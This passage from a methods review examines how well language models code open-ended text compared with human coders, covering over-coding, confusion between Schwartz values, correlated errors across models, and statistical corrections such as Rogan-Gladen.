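| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 65% | 23% |
| ELA (English) Skills Development | 61% | 30% |
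| Research and Source Analysis | 62% | 33% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 56% | 32% |
| Special Education (IEP) | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 35% | 71% |
| Tiered Scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 21% | 75% |

The researchers put 12 codes in the group where models did better and 15 in the group where people were needed. They think people did better where a coder has to recognize a teaching purpose that the message does not state. For instance, to code a request as a summative assessment, the coder has to infer that the test is meant to grade students at the end of a unit, not to check their progress along the way.

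The usual reasoning fits English skills and lesson planning least well, because human coders agreed with each other fairly well on both (.48 and .50), yet the expert more often sided with the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a conservative reading and applied the codes too rarely. That explains why the expert liked the models' additional uses of the English code, but not why, when a person applied the code and the model did not, the expert preferred the set without it 70% of the time. In those cases the human coder had apparently applied the code too readily.

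We also can't be certain that all three people shared the reading the expert rejected. Each comparison included only one person's codes, and the other two might have disagreed with that person on the disputed messages.

The percentages are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs, and 11 wins out of 18, or 61%, is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to 83%. The expert also chose between whole sets, so a code's percentage could rise or fall because of the other codes in its set. CoVal's test against rankings similarly could not isolate a single criterion. The large gaps, such as the one for tiered scaffolding, are probably real, but the smaller ones may not be.

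### The same texts divide people and models

Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three people code the same texts, with no expert judge. They took one yes-or-no coding task, such as whether a passage is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science papers and drew 100 texts for each task. The three people were the researchers themselves, doctoral students who used the same written instructions as the models and deliberately did not train on the tasks or discuss difficult cases. This makes the comparison fairer to the models than Liu and colleagues' was, but a properly trained team would probably have agreed more.

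Krippendorff's alpha among the three human coders ranged from .869 for negative campaigning to −.022 for emotive rhetoric. The researchers split the tasks by alpha into two groups of seven. The last column leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| Tasks | Average alpha between people | Average alpha between a model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | .61 | .47 to .64, depending on the model |
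| Lower human agreement | .28 | .29 to .44, depending on the model |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and where people agreed less, so did the models. The researchers call this observational equivalence, meaning that one could not identify the human coder from the pattern of agreement alone.

They then checked whether the models disagreed with people on the same texts where people disagreed with each other. They set one person's codes aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two people agreed, and measured how often the models matched the codes they had set aside. In the group with higher human agreement, the models matched that person's codes 89% of the time where the other two agreed and 66% where they did not. In the other group, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people,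 where the chance that two randomly drawn model answers differed rose from about 8% to about 25%.

The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, but the 66% suggests that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. When two of three people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third is always in the majority, so the models sided with the majority in about two thirds of these splits. If both answers had been equally defensible, we might expect a figure closer to half. Some of the lone dissenters probably made a mistake or chose a less natural reading, though the figure could also be high because many of the concepts are rare and both people and models tend to answer "no".

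Experts also disagreed about the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists who specialize in the subjects of two of the papers coded 20 texts from their own field. The models had agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models had agreed and 60% of the time on the rest, where chance agreement would be 50%.

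Who does the human coding also matters. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers from an online panel, who consistently agreed less with the three coders than the models did. On the easy texts in the expert comparison, crowd workers matched the experts 68% of the time and models did so about 90% of the time. Validating a good model against one crowd worker's codes would have counted many of the worker's mistakes as the model's.

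### What raises or lowers agreement

Agreement is highest when the writer explicitly states what the code covers. In Liu and colleagues' study, the average similarity between people and models was .63 for "Grading", which a coder can often recognize from the wording, and .03 for "Professional Development Needs", which a teacher seldom spells out. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, cites earlier work in which annotators agreed least on evaluations that the writer only implied. Nakamura and colleagues' coders disagreed about a sentence in which a politician compares the health system to a high-wire act, with families "in danger of falling off". It could count as moral rhetoric because it appeals to concern for those families, but like many sentences in value rationales, it never says that anything is right or wrong.

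Clearer rules improve agreement. For the task on an adversary's domestic politics, where alpha had been .27, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a new codebook with sharper definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three people recoded the same texts, their alpha rose to .64, and several models reached between .54 and .64 with them. Part of the human gain may come from the coders having seen the texts before and, presumably, having thought about the hard cases while rewriting the rules. The models had no such advantage, yet most of the recent ones also improved. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

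The rules also mattered more than other parts of the prompt. The researchers ran seven open models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by switching six components on and off. Classification rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, compared with just over 1 point for assigning the model a role and less than 1 for asking it to reason step by step. These gains are all small next to the gain from rewriting the codebook, so a researcher with a few days to spare would gain more by working on the definitions.

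The number of codes matters less than one might expect, although a longer list gives coders more ways to differ and 72 codes are a lot to keep in mind. People coding emotive rhetoric had only two options and did no better than chance. When Nakamura and colleagues repeated their test with a detailed codebook of 12 categories for political violence, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of .64 and .67 with the original codes. On a task with three categories, the two models reached only about .44, close to the .45 among the original human coders. The 12 types of violence were presumably easier to tell apart than the three categories.

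The choice of model made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gap in the ranking between the best and worst models was fourteen times the gap between the best model and the best person. In the political science tasks, most recent models performed about the same. The tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why, but a yes-or-no question gives a weaker model fewer chances to do worse than a stronger one. A team that picks a model for its price should at least test it on the team's own codebook first.

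### Disagreement as information

If careful coders disagree because a text supports two readings, forcing them to agree discards information about the text. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators often signals ambiguity rather than noise. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger made a similar proposal for educational data in 2025, and Liu and colleagues take it up. In a study of values, disagreement between coders could show that two categories overlap or that a participant's answer needs a follow-up question.

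When people rate whether a joke is offensive, each rater reports their own reaction, so a divided panel reflects a real division of opinion. This reasoning is sometimes wrongly extended to coders of value rationales, who report what somebody else values. If two coders read "don't lecture me" differently, it means that they don't know what one participant wanted, not that the public is divided about autonomy. Their disagreement is information about the sentence and the codebook, and only indirectly about anyone's values.

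A coder in the minority can be right, particularly if they know something about the writer's background that the others don't. Majority voting hides such cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that it raised alpha by about .08 when they combined the human coders' codes and by about .07 when they combined the models' codes, but they caution that this does not make the codes more accurate.

The practical objection is that counting how many people asked for privacy requires a rule for the split cases. Suppose three coders read 100 rationales. All three see privacy in 30, two see it in another 10, only one sees it in another 20, and none see it in the other 40. Privacy then has a share of 30% if the rule is unanimity, 40% if it is a majority and 60% if one coder is enough. None of these rules is neutral, and a researcher who calls disagreement informative but publishes only the 40% has still applied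 the majority rule and left the disagreement out of the result.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest publishing a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper end counts every one as a yes. If all 30 split rationales are ambiguous, the range here is 30% to 60%.

For a large collection, they use disagreement between models to flag texts that are probably ambiguous, then correct the total by having a person check a random sample. Suppose the models flag 20% of texts. In a sample of 100, the person finds eight ambiguous texts that the models missed and three flagged texts that are clear. The corrected share is 20% + 8% − 3%, or 25%, and the range is 25 percentage points wide. The range shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but it may not be very useful. On PRISM, where even the human coders often disagreed, the ranges for many categories could be so wide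 that they overlap, leaving the ranking of what people want from AI partly undecided. The method also assumes that the codes for the unambiguous texts are correct, although the researchers offer an extension that relaxes this assumption.

### Why agreement among models is not enough

Adding more models is not a reliable substitute for the human check, because the models may make the same mistakes. If three coders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look much more accurate than it is.

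Models seem to make related mistakes. Before language models were in common use, He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, found that two very different statistical programs tended to err on the same survey answers, and concluded that a second automated coder would be redundant. In Liu and colleagues' study, the similarity between two models ranged from .37 to .68, higher than the similarity between any model and the human coders. When all five models assigned a code, a human coder had also assigned it 63% of the time, compared with 12% when only one model did. Agreement among models is therefore a useful sign, but unanimous models still disagreed with the human coder in more than a third of cases. This is not an error rate, because the human codes can also be wrong.

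Some studies now rely on models alone. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, had three models from different companies code 756 answers from engineering students about how they use AI. For codes that came up at least 5% of the time, the median Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was .88. The three models gave identical sets of codes to 59% of the answers, and a fourth model decided the rest. No person coded a sample for comparison. Geng and colleagues say the .88 establishes the reliability of the coding, not its validity, and they use the codes only for descriptive charts. A developer who wanted to put such counts into a model specification would also need evidence that the codes are valid.

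A model and a human coder can agree on a label that the text does not support. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examined what models do when a text names someone but does not state the attribute they have to code. The models often supplied it from memory. For example, a text might mention a senator without giving a party, and the model would code the party anyway. The label is true, and human coders who are free to use what they know will choose it too, so comparing their labels with the model's will not reveal that the model broke the codebook's rule to code what the text says. This fault should be uncommon in survey answers about AI, which rarely depend on knowing who a named person is. A related fault could be common, in which people and models both assume that someone who asks for a "safe" AI also wants privacy, because the two often go together.

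### Asking the writers

The person who wrote a rationale knows things about it that no coder does. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports on 123 social media users who submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each expressed. Six other people and five models then labelled every post. Neither group matched the writers' own labels well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to .45 depending on the emotion.

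The models did better than the people, however. Averaged over the emotions, they found 50% of what the authors had marked. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author found 29%, and annotators who differed in at least two of these found 24%. The models found more without being less accurate, since about 38% of their labels were correct, the same as for the annotators who matched the author. If the researchers had used the human annotators' labels as the answer key, they would have marked many of the models' correct labels as errors. The models also agreed with each other more than the people did, even though they missed half of what the authors had marked. This task differs from coding values because it concerns emotions and more than half of the posts included images, but both tasks require a coder to infer a state of mind from a short text.

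Another approach is to show people a code for what they wrote and ask if it fits. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, a survey of 1,800 people. A third of them talked to a chatbot that coded their answers immediately and asked them to confirm the codes. Depending on the question, respondents accepted between 92% and 96% of the proposed codes. Human coders who later checked 100 answers per question accepted between 61% and 91%. For people's reasons for their view of the economy, respondents accepted 96% of the codes and human coders accepted 67%.

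The respondents may have understood their own answers better than the coders did. Barari and colleagues think respondents were mostly inclined to say yes, and there is some evidence for this, since respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Both explanations may be partly true. Proposing a deliberately wrong code to a few respondents would show how many people agree to anything.

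Professional coders are also susceptible to this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators who review a model's suggestions often adopt them, which makes the model look more accurate when researchers score it against the reviewed labels. Readers should therefore be cautious about the finding in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) that everyone the researchers consulted said GPT-5's coding reflected their own categorizations. The study's independent comparison is better evidence. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement, human coders scored .68 with each other and .61 with GPT-5.

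Only one of these studies asked people about their own values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a companion bot for about a month. A model then predicted from the chats how each person would answer a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. It gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two sets of random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by much. When participants saw the model's profile of them and the one from their own questionnaire without labels, 75% preferred the one from their questionnaire.

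Some of the errors would be hard for an outside coder to notice. The model coded one participant as not caring about being wealthy, partly because they had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It gave another a low score for national security because the subject had never come up, although he had rated it 5 out of 6. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. This is a serious problem for any method that shows writers the model's reasoning before asking for their opinion. It would be safer to have them choose from the list of categories first.

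Writers are sometimes wrong about themselves. One participant in the same study admitted misreading several questionnaire items, and another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale. More importantly, writers can only settle what they meant. The codebook determines whether that meaning fits a category, and a writer who has not read its definitions could easily confirm a label like "autonomy" in the wrong sense.

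## In which directions do model coders err?

Models often assign too many categories when they judge each one separately, although the opposite happens with some models and tasks. When they have to pick a single value, they confuse certain pairs of values, often mistaking one for the other much more than the reverse. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them doesn't remove those mistakes. Researchers have much better evidence that these tendencies exist than of what causes them.

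Random errors go both ways and partly cancel out in a count, but systematic errors lean one way, and alpha doesn't show which. Suppose 50 of 100 rationales ask for honesty. Coder A marks all 50 and 10 others, while coder B marks 40 of the 50 and no others.

| | A: yes | A: no | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty present (50 texts) | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Honesty absent (50 texts) | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

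Coders A and B both have an alpha of .80 with the correct codes, but A reports that 60% of people want honesty and B reports 40%. A's mistakes are false positives and B's are misses. A marked honesty in 10 of the 50 texts without it, so A's false positive rate is 20%. B's miss rate is also 20%.

When Liu and colleagues had four models code their teacher messages twice, kappa between the two runs was between .87 and .995, so most of the models' disagreements with human coders were not random slips.

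### Over-coding and under-coding

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, tested ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and the models then judged whether each of 19 codes applied to each answer. The answers averaged about 14 words, so many of them were as short as the briefest value rationales.

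All three models assigned most of the codes too often. ChatGPT matched the sociologists on 90.9% of the marks, but high agreement is easy to reach when most codes are rare, and small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes reached 96.9%. The over-coding was also uneven. The sociologists found secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In ChatGPT's codes, the ratio was about 3.

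Liu and colleagues describe the 2025 journal version by Ashwin and colleagues as finding over-prediction of more than five to one in certain categories. The 2023 paper reports over-prediction as a share of all answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even a coder that makes few errors can reach a ratio of five to one if the category is rare. If 1% of texts mention privacy, a coder that finds all of them and wrongly marks 4% of the rest will report privacy in about 5% of texts.

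Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models brought "pre-conceptions" from their training data to the task, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that models infer more than the text states. The prompt for religious aspirations limited the code to cases where the parent explicitly expressed such a wish, but the 2023 version of ChatGPT still over-coded it.

Each code had its own prompt, which rules out a third explanation for this result, that listing every category in one prompt makes the model more likely to use each one. However, two of the four worked examples in the prompt for religious aspirations receive the code, which may have made a fairly rare code look common. This would be easy to test by changing the share of positive examples.

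Marston and colleagues cite an audit of coding errors by Jennings and colleagues (2025), in which the models read too much into tone, lost track of meaning across parts of a transcript, and confused hypothetical events with ones people had experienced. These errors fit the idea that models infer too much, but classifying them doesn't establish their cause.

### Fewer misses, more false positives

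Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 texts. The models judged whether each text expressed each of five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the foundations present and the annotators missed 52.7%. The false positive rates were 16.1% for the models and 10.1% for the annotators.

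Skorski and Landowska call the models' false positive rate "slightly higher", but that depends on which people the models are compared with. The results below are averages of the rates they publish for each foundation.

| Texts | Human coders | Misses, people | Misses, models | False positives, people | False positives, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 50% | 15% | 6% | 17% |
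| Tweets | 23 trained coders | 51% | 18% | 8% | 19% |
| News excerpts | 654 crowd workers | 58% | 23% | 15% | 13% |

The models produced two to three times as many false positives as the trained coders. The overall gap between models and humans looks small only because crowd workers also produced so many. When coding tweets for care, the models had false positive rates between 28% and 36%, compared with 7% for human coders.

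False positives also matter more for rare categories, because more texts lack the category and could be wrongly coded as having it. At the overall error rates, if a foundation were present in 10% of texts, models would code it in about 23% and people in about 14%. If it were present in 30%, models would code it in about 35% and people in about 21%. Models would therefore over-code both foundations, while people would over-code the rare one and under-code the common one.

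All these rates depend on how the researchers decided which foundations were present. They used a version of the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the correct label for each text and each coder's error rates at the same time. It gives more weight to coders whose labels fit the overall pattern. The researchers included each model as one more coder alongside the human annotators. The news excerpts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a model's own labels were a large share of the evidence used to judge it. This could have made the models look better and the crowd workers worse.

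A different rule can reverse the direction of the error. Skorski and Landowska mention an earlier study of theirs in which a foundation counted as present if at least one annotator had marked it. Under that rule, the models missed more than expected. In the earlier example of three coders looking for privacy, at least two saw it in 40 texts and at least one saw it in 60. A model that marked 50 texts would over-code by the two-coder standard and under-code by the one-coder standard.

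Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to check posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the human annotators had. The expert mostly sided with the models, which supports the researchers' view that human annotators are too conservative. But the check covered posts selected for this kind of disagreement, so it can't show how often annotators miss moral content.

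One of their examples looks more like over-coding by the model. In an angry comment about a therapist, the writer calls someone's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude marked all five foundations as present, including sanctity because the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. The writer does not say this, and a stricter coder would probably have left sanctity out. Claude had to mark each foundation true or false from a prompt that listed all five without defining them. This may have made it more likely to mark them all true, but the main experiments used only this prompt, so they did not test its effect.

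### When models find too little

Over-coding is common but not universal. The model coder over-coded on PRISM despite being prompted to code only what was clearly in the text. GPT-4o, however, under-coded teacher messages. Liu and colleagues report that it found only 27% of the codes that people had assigned, and that half of the codes it gave matched the human codes. The other four models found between 42% and 50% of the human codes. GPT-4o's low rate is more striking because the human coders apparently under-coded some categories too.

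Models also found too little in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts. On average, they marked sarcasm a quarter as often as people did and hateful content a fifth as often. They used "Other" and "neutral" roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as people. *MultiSoc-4D* calls this label collapse and attributes it to the instructions. Models may well default to fallback labels in uncertain cases. But writers rarely announce sarcasm, so coders have to infer it, and the models seem to have inferred too little here.

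The codebook can also push coders in one direction. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule to code every unclear text as zero may increase agreement but reduce validity. Such a rule makes both people and models assign the category less often.

People sometimes over-code too. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) coded cognitive biases in comments that covert AI agents had posted in a field experiment. Human annotators tended to mark emotional comments as showing a bias based on feeling. The model applied a stricter standard that excluded general emotion, and by that standard the people were over-coding. A codebook that specified how much emotion was enough might have removed much of the difference.

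### Confusing one value with another

Coders can also assign the right number of categories but the wrong ones. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, studied this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They had 21 models rank the three values that best fit each text, and analysed the 20 models whose output was reliable. The first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of the three choices matched it 89.2% of the time.

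Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and ValueLlama, which specializes in values, had chosen the reference labels. They labelled 43,165 candidate texts and agreed on 14,516, from which the researchers selected the final 1,000. Twelve people then checked these texts, with two of them independently picking a value from the list for each text. Both picked the reference value for 611 texts, and at least one did for 950.

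The second figure is less impressive than it looks because each text had two chances to match. Individual annotators matched the reference 78.1% of the time, and two people with that success rate would produce at least one match on about 95% of texts if their errors were independent. The selection also favoured texts that were clear to models, so ordinary rationales would probably cause more confusion.

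Of the models' errors, 50.9% were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. The expected share was 24.4%, which the researchers estimated by shuffling each model's wrong labels while keeping its preference for certain labels the same. Eight confusions were more frequent than expected and recurred across models. These are four of them.

| Reference value | Value chosen instead | How often | Reverse confusion | What seems to happen |
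|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Pleasure outweighs novelty |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes the safety it brings |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | An inherited custom becomes obedience |

Models also tended to code security as power, mistaking protective control for dominance, more than four times as often as their general label preferences would predict. The boundary between stimulation and hedonism seems unclear, since models mistook each for the other at similar rates. Errors in the other three pairs in the table are strongly one-sided, so they do not cancel out. Suppose someone writes that AI "should treat people the same wherever they come from" (an invented example). A model that codes this as benevolence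 records a demand for equal treatment as a wish for kindness.

As a result, the models recognized only 47.5% of the universalism texts, although they were usually right when they used the label. Kostina and colleagues' models assigned security too often. The confusion with conformity might help explain this, but the connection is uncertain because of the opposite error, labeling security as power.

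The explanations in the last column of the table come from the researchers' reading of 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same confusion. The researchers did not test these explanations by changing the texts, but they did rule out text length as a cause, since it had no relation to accuracy. A simpler explanation may be that the models saw only the names of the values, while the human annotators had definitions and examples. "Benevolence" sounds like a word for kindness in general, but Schwartz's definition limits it to people close to oneself. Adding the definitions to the prompt would test this, and the researchers acknowledge that it might change the confusions.

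The paper does not break down the human coders' errors by direction, so it is unclear whether they make the same mistakes less often than the models. All eight confusions persisted in the 611 texts where both human coders had confirmed the reference label, so doubtful labels do not fully explain them.

The severity of the confusions depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse mistake with 66% of the stimulation texts. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, had fairly low rates of most confusions. A correction based on one model's errors could therefore make another model's counts less accurate.

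Multi-label coding might hide these confusions without removing them. When a model's first choice was wrong but close to the reference value on the circle, the reference value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time. A prompt that allowed several values might produce both universalism and benevolence, so the model would find the right value but apply the neighbouring one too often.

### Differences between groups of people

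Errors can also depend on who is speaking. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether each method's errors were related to the interviewees' refugee status, gender, education, income and other characteristics. They found strong evidence of this in many of the 19 codes for the language models, but in only one for the small classifiers trained on human codes. For example, low educational ambitions for a child were more common among refugees than among hosts in the sociologists' coding, but ChatGPT's coding did not show this difference.

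The researchers think the models may have learned too little about these communities, which rarely appear in training data. That is plausible, but they did not compare the results with those for a better-represented group. Translation is another possible cause, since the models read machine translations into English. Interviews conducted in Rohingya were first transcribed in Bengali, and that extra step could have lost more meaning. The small classifiers' better results are some evidence against this explanation, but those classifiers had also learned from human codes for the same interviews.

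Another kind of group bias occurs when a model's labels match some groups of annotators better than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports the highest model error for Black evaluators in one analysis. The researchers also ran 21 tests on additional datasets, but none showed a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. In one dataset, the model's disagreement with annotators ranged from 26% to 35% across ethnic groups, a gap that chance could easily explain.

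Those null results are fairly weak evidence of equal treatment. Some groups may have had as few as 30 annotations, and with so few, an error rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The study also concerns the people who judge a text, not those who write it. A model's ratings of offensiveness could match one group's more closely than another's even if the model interprets every group's requests equally well.

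The size of group differences may depend on the model. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports kappa for identity categories including gender, religion and profession. In one set of tests, kappa varied only from .71 to .75 across the categories for Llama 3.1 (8B), but from .59 to .73 for Llama 3.2 (11B). Two of the seven models, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Mistral (7B), had kappas below .20 for every category in those tests, so a poor choice of model could lower kappa more than the differences between categories do.

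None of these studies isolates the effect of a writer's dialect or politics. That would require texts that make the same request in different ways, such as a rationale written in two dialects, or the same objection to censorship in left-wing and right-wing language. Without such pairs, it is hard to tell whether a model codes two groups differently because it miscodes one group's texts or because the groups want different things. Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Models over-coded English texts in some studies and under-coded Bengali posts in another, but the studies also used different categories and models.

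### Mistakes that models have in common

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli recorded where each model was wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. The average correlation was .391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

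effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × .391), or 2.18 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two chatbot responses. The last column in the table shows the accuracy a simulation predicted for models that had the same individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently.

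| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice of response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote was clearly worse than the best single model on three of the four tasks and practically equal to it on the other. Researchers would need an answer key to know which model is best, so a vote can still be a reasonable choice. But the nine models' errors were not independent. On the first task, all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number under independence is less than one. These shared errors leaned toward "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items but made up 51% of the models' wrong answers on those 51.

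*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

More sophisticated ways of combining the answers do not solve this. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which did slightly worse than a simple vote on the first task and never closed more than about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) explains that the method assumes coders err independently given the true label, an assumption that models with shared training data violate. If most of them make the same mistake, the method can treat the coder who disagrees as unreliable.

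Varying the prompt has a similar limitation. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), combining the answers to ten differently worded prompts raised average consistency to .95 on one task, but the researchers caution that the combined answers are not necessarily more correct.

Shared errors also occur in multi-label coding. In Liu and colleagues' study, 32% of the codes that people had assigned were not assigned by any of the five models. Some of those human codes were probably wrong, but voting among the models could not have recovered the correct ones.

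The usual explanation for models making similar errors is that they learn from similar data. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and changing the randomness of the output had almost no effect, so the prompt is an unlikely cause. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. This is a statistical association between existing models, and testing the explanation directly would require training models on different data and comparing their errors.

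In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), however, seven models looked for six features of synchrony, such as people moving together, in ethnographic texts. On all six, the models agreed with each other less than human coders did. Llama 3.2 Instruct marked the features as present in nearly every text and had almost no agreement with the other models. Models that disagree this much have fewer errors in common, but a vote among them is also not very useful unless most of them are right on most texts.

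Human errors seem to be less correlated than model errors. Kohli estimates that human panels provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people because the majority of the same human annotators defined the correct answer, so a misreading that most of them shared counted as correct.

The Russian texts provide another comparison because models chose their reference labels. Chetvergov and colleagues' two annotators both rejected the reference value on 50 of the 1,000 texts, close to the 48 expected if their errors were independent. They chose the same alternative on only 13 of those 50. The selection of clear texts and the annotators' working alone may help explain these results. A person who only reviews a model's suggestions, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, may not provide an independent judgment.

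## How do coding errors change the conclusions drawn from the data?

Coding errors that occur at the same rate in every group usually make the groups look more alike than they are. Errors that are more common in one group than in another can create a false difference, hide a real one or reverse it. Researchers can correct for these errors if people code a random sample of the texts, but the corrected figures often have margins of error too wide for researchers to detect small differences.

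### A gap that does not exist

Two rates describe how a coder errs on a yes-or-no category. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the value that the coder marks yes, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of texts without the value that the coder marks no, or 1 minus the false positive rate. Together with the true share, they determine what the coder will report:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

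Suppose two groups of 1,000 people write about what they want from AI, and 20% of each group want privacy. The model coder has a sensitivity of .85 for both groups. Its specificity is .95 for group A but only .85 for group B, perhaps because it reads translations of group B's answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who want privacy | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, coded yes | 170 | 170 |
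| People who don't want privacy | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, coded yes | 40 | 120 |
| Reported share | 21% | 29% |

A standard significance test gives the eight-point gap a p-value below .0001, although the groups want the same thing. The test accounts for chance in who ended up in each group but not for coding errors. Surveying more people would only make the false gap look more certain.

A coder that is right on 89% of the marks, as in this example, can still produce misleading confidence intervals, although many researchers would consider that accuracy good enough. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a coder with 90% accuracy whose errors were related to the variables under study. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

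If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the result, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this gives (.21 + .95 − 1) / (.85 + .95 − 1), which is .16/.80, or 20%. For group B, it gives .14/.70, also 20%.

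The correction works here because it uses separate error rates for each group. If a researcher instead checked the model on a mixed sample and applied the average specificity of .90 to both groups, the corrected shares would be 14.7% and 25.3%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to almost 11.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found the same problem in real data. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not and compared its labels with the majority view of crowd raters. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. People address each other more often deep in a thread. By Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while by the raters' labels it fell by 0.12. Correcting with a single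 set of error rates for all comments increased the false rise to 2.02 points.

The researchers also replaced "you" with "they" in a 5% sample of the data, which removed two thirds of the distortion, so the word was a major cause. A similar cue could easily distort the coding of value rationales. If a model mistook polite phrasing for a request that AI be polite, groups that write more politely would seem to want more polite AI.

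Coding errors can change the conclusions even when the agreement score is high. Yue and Vance calculated that a coder with a kappa of .9 on these comments could produce any result from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where in the threads its few errors were.

### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

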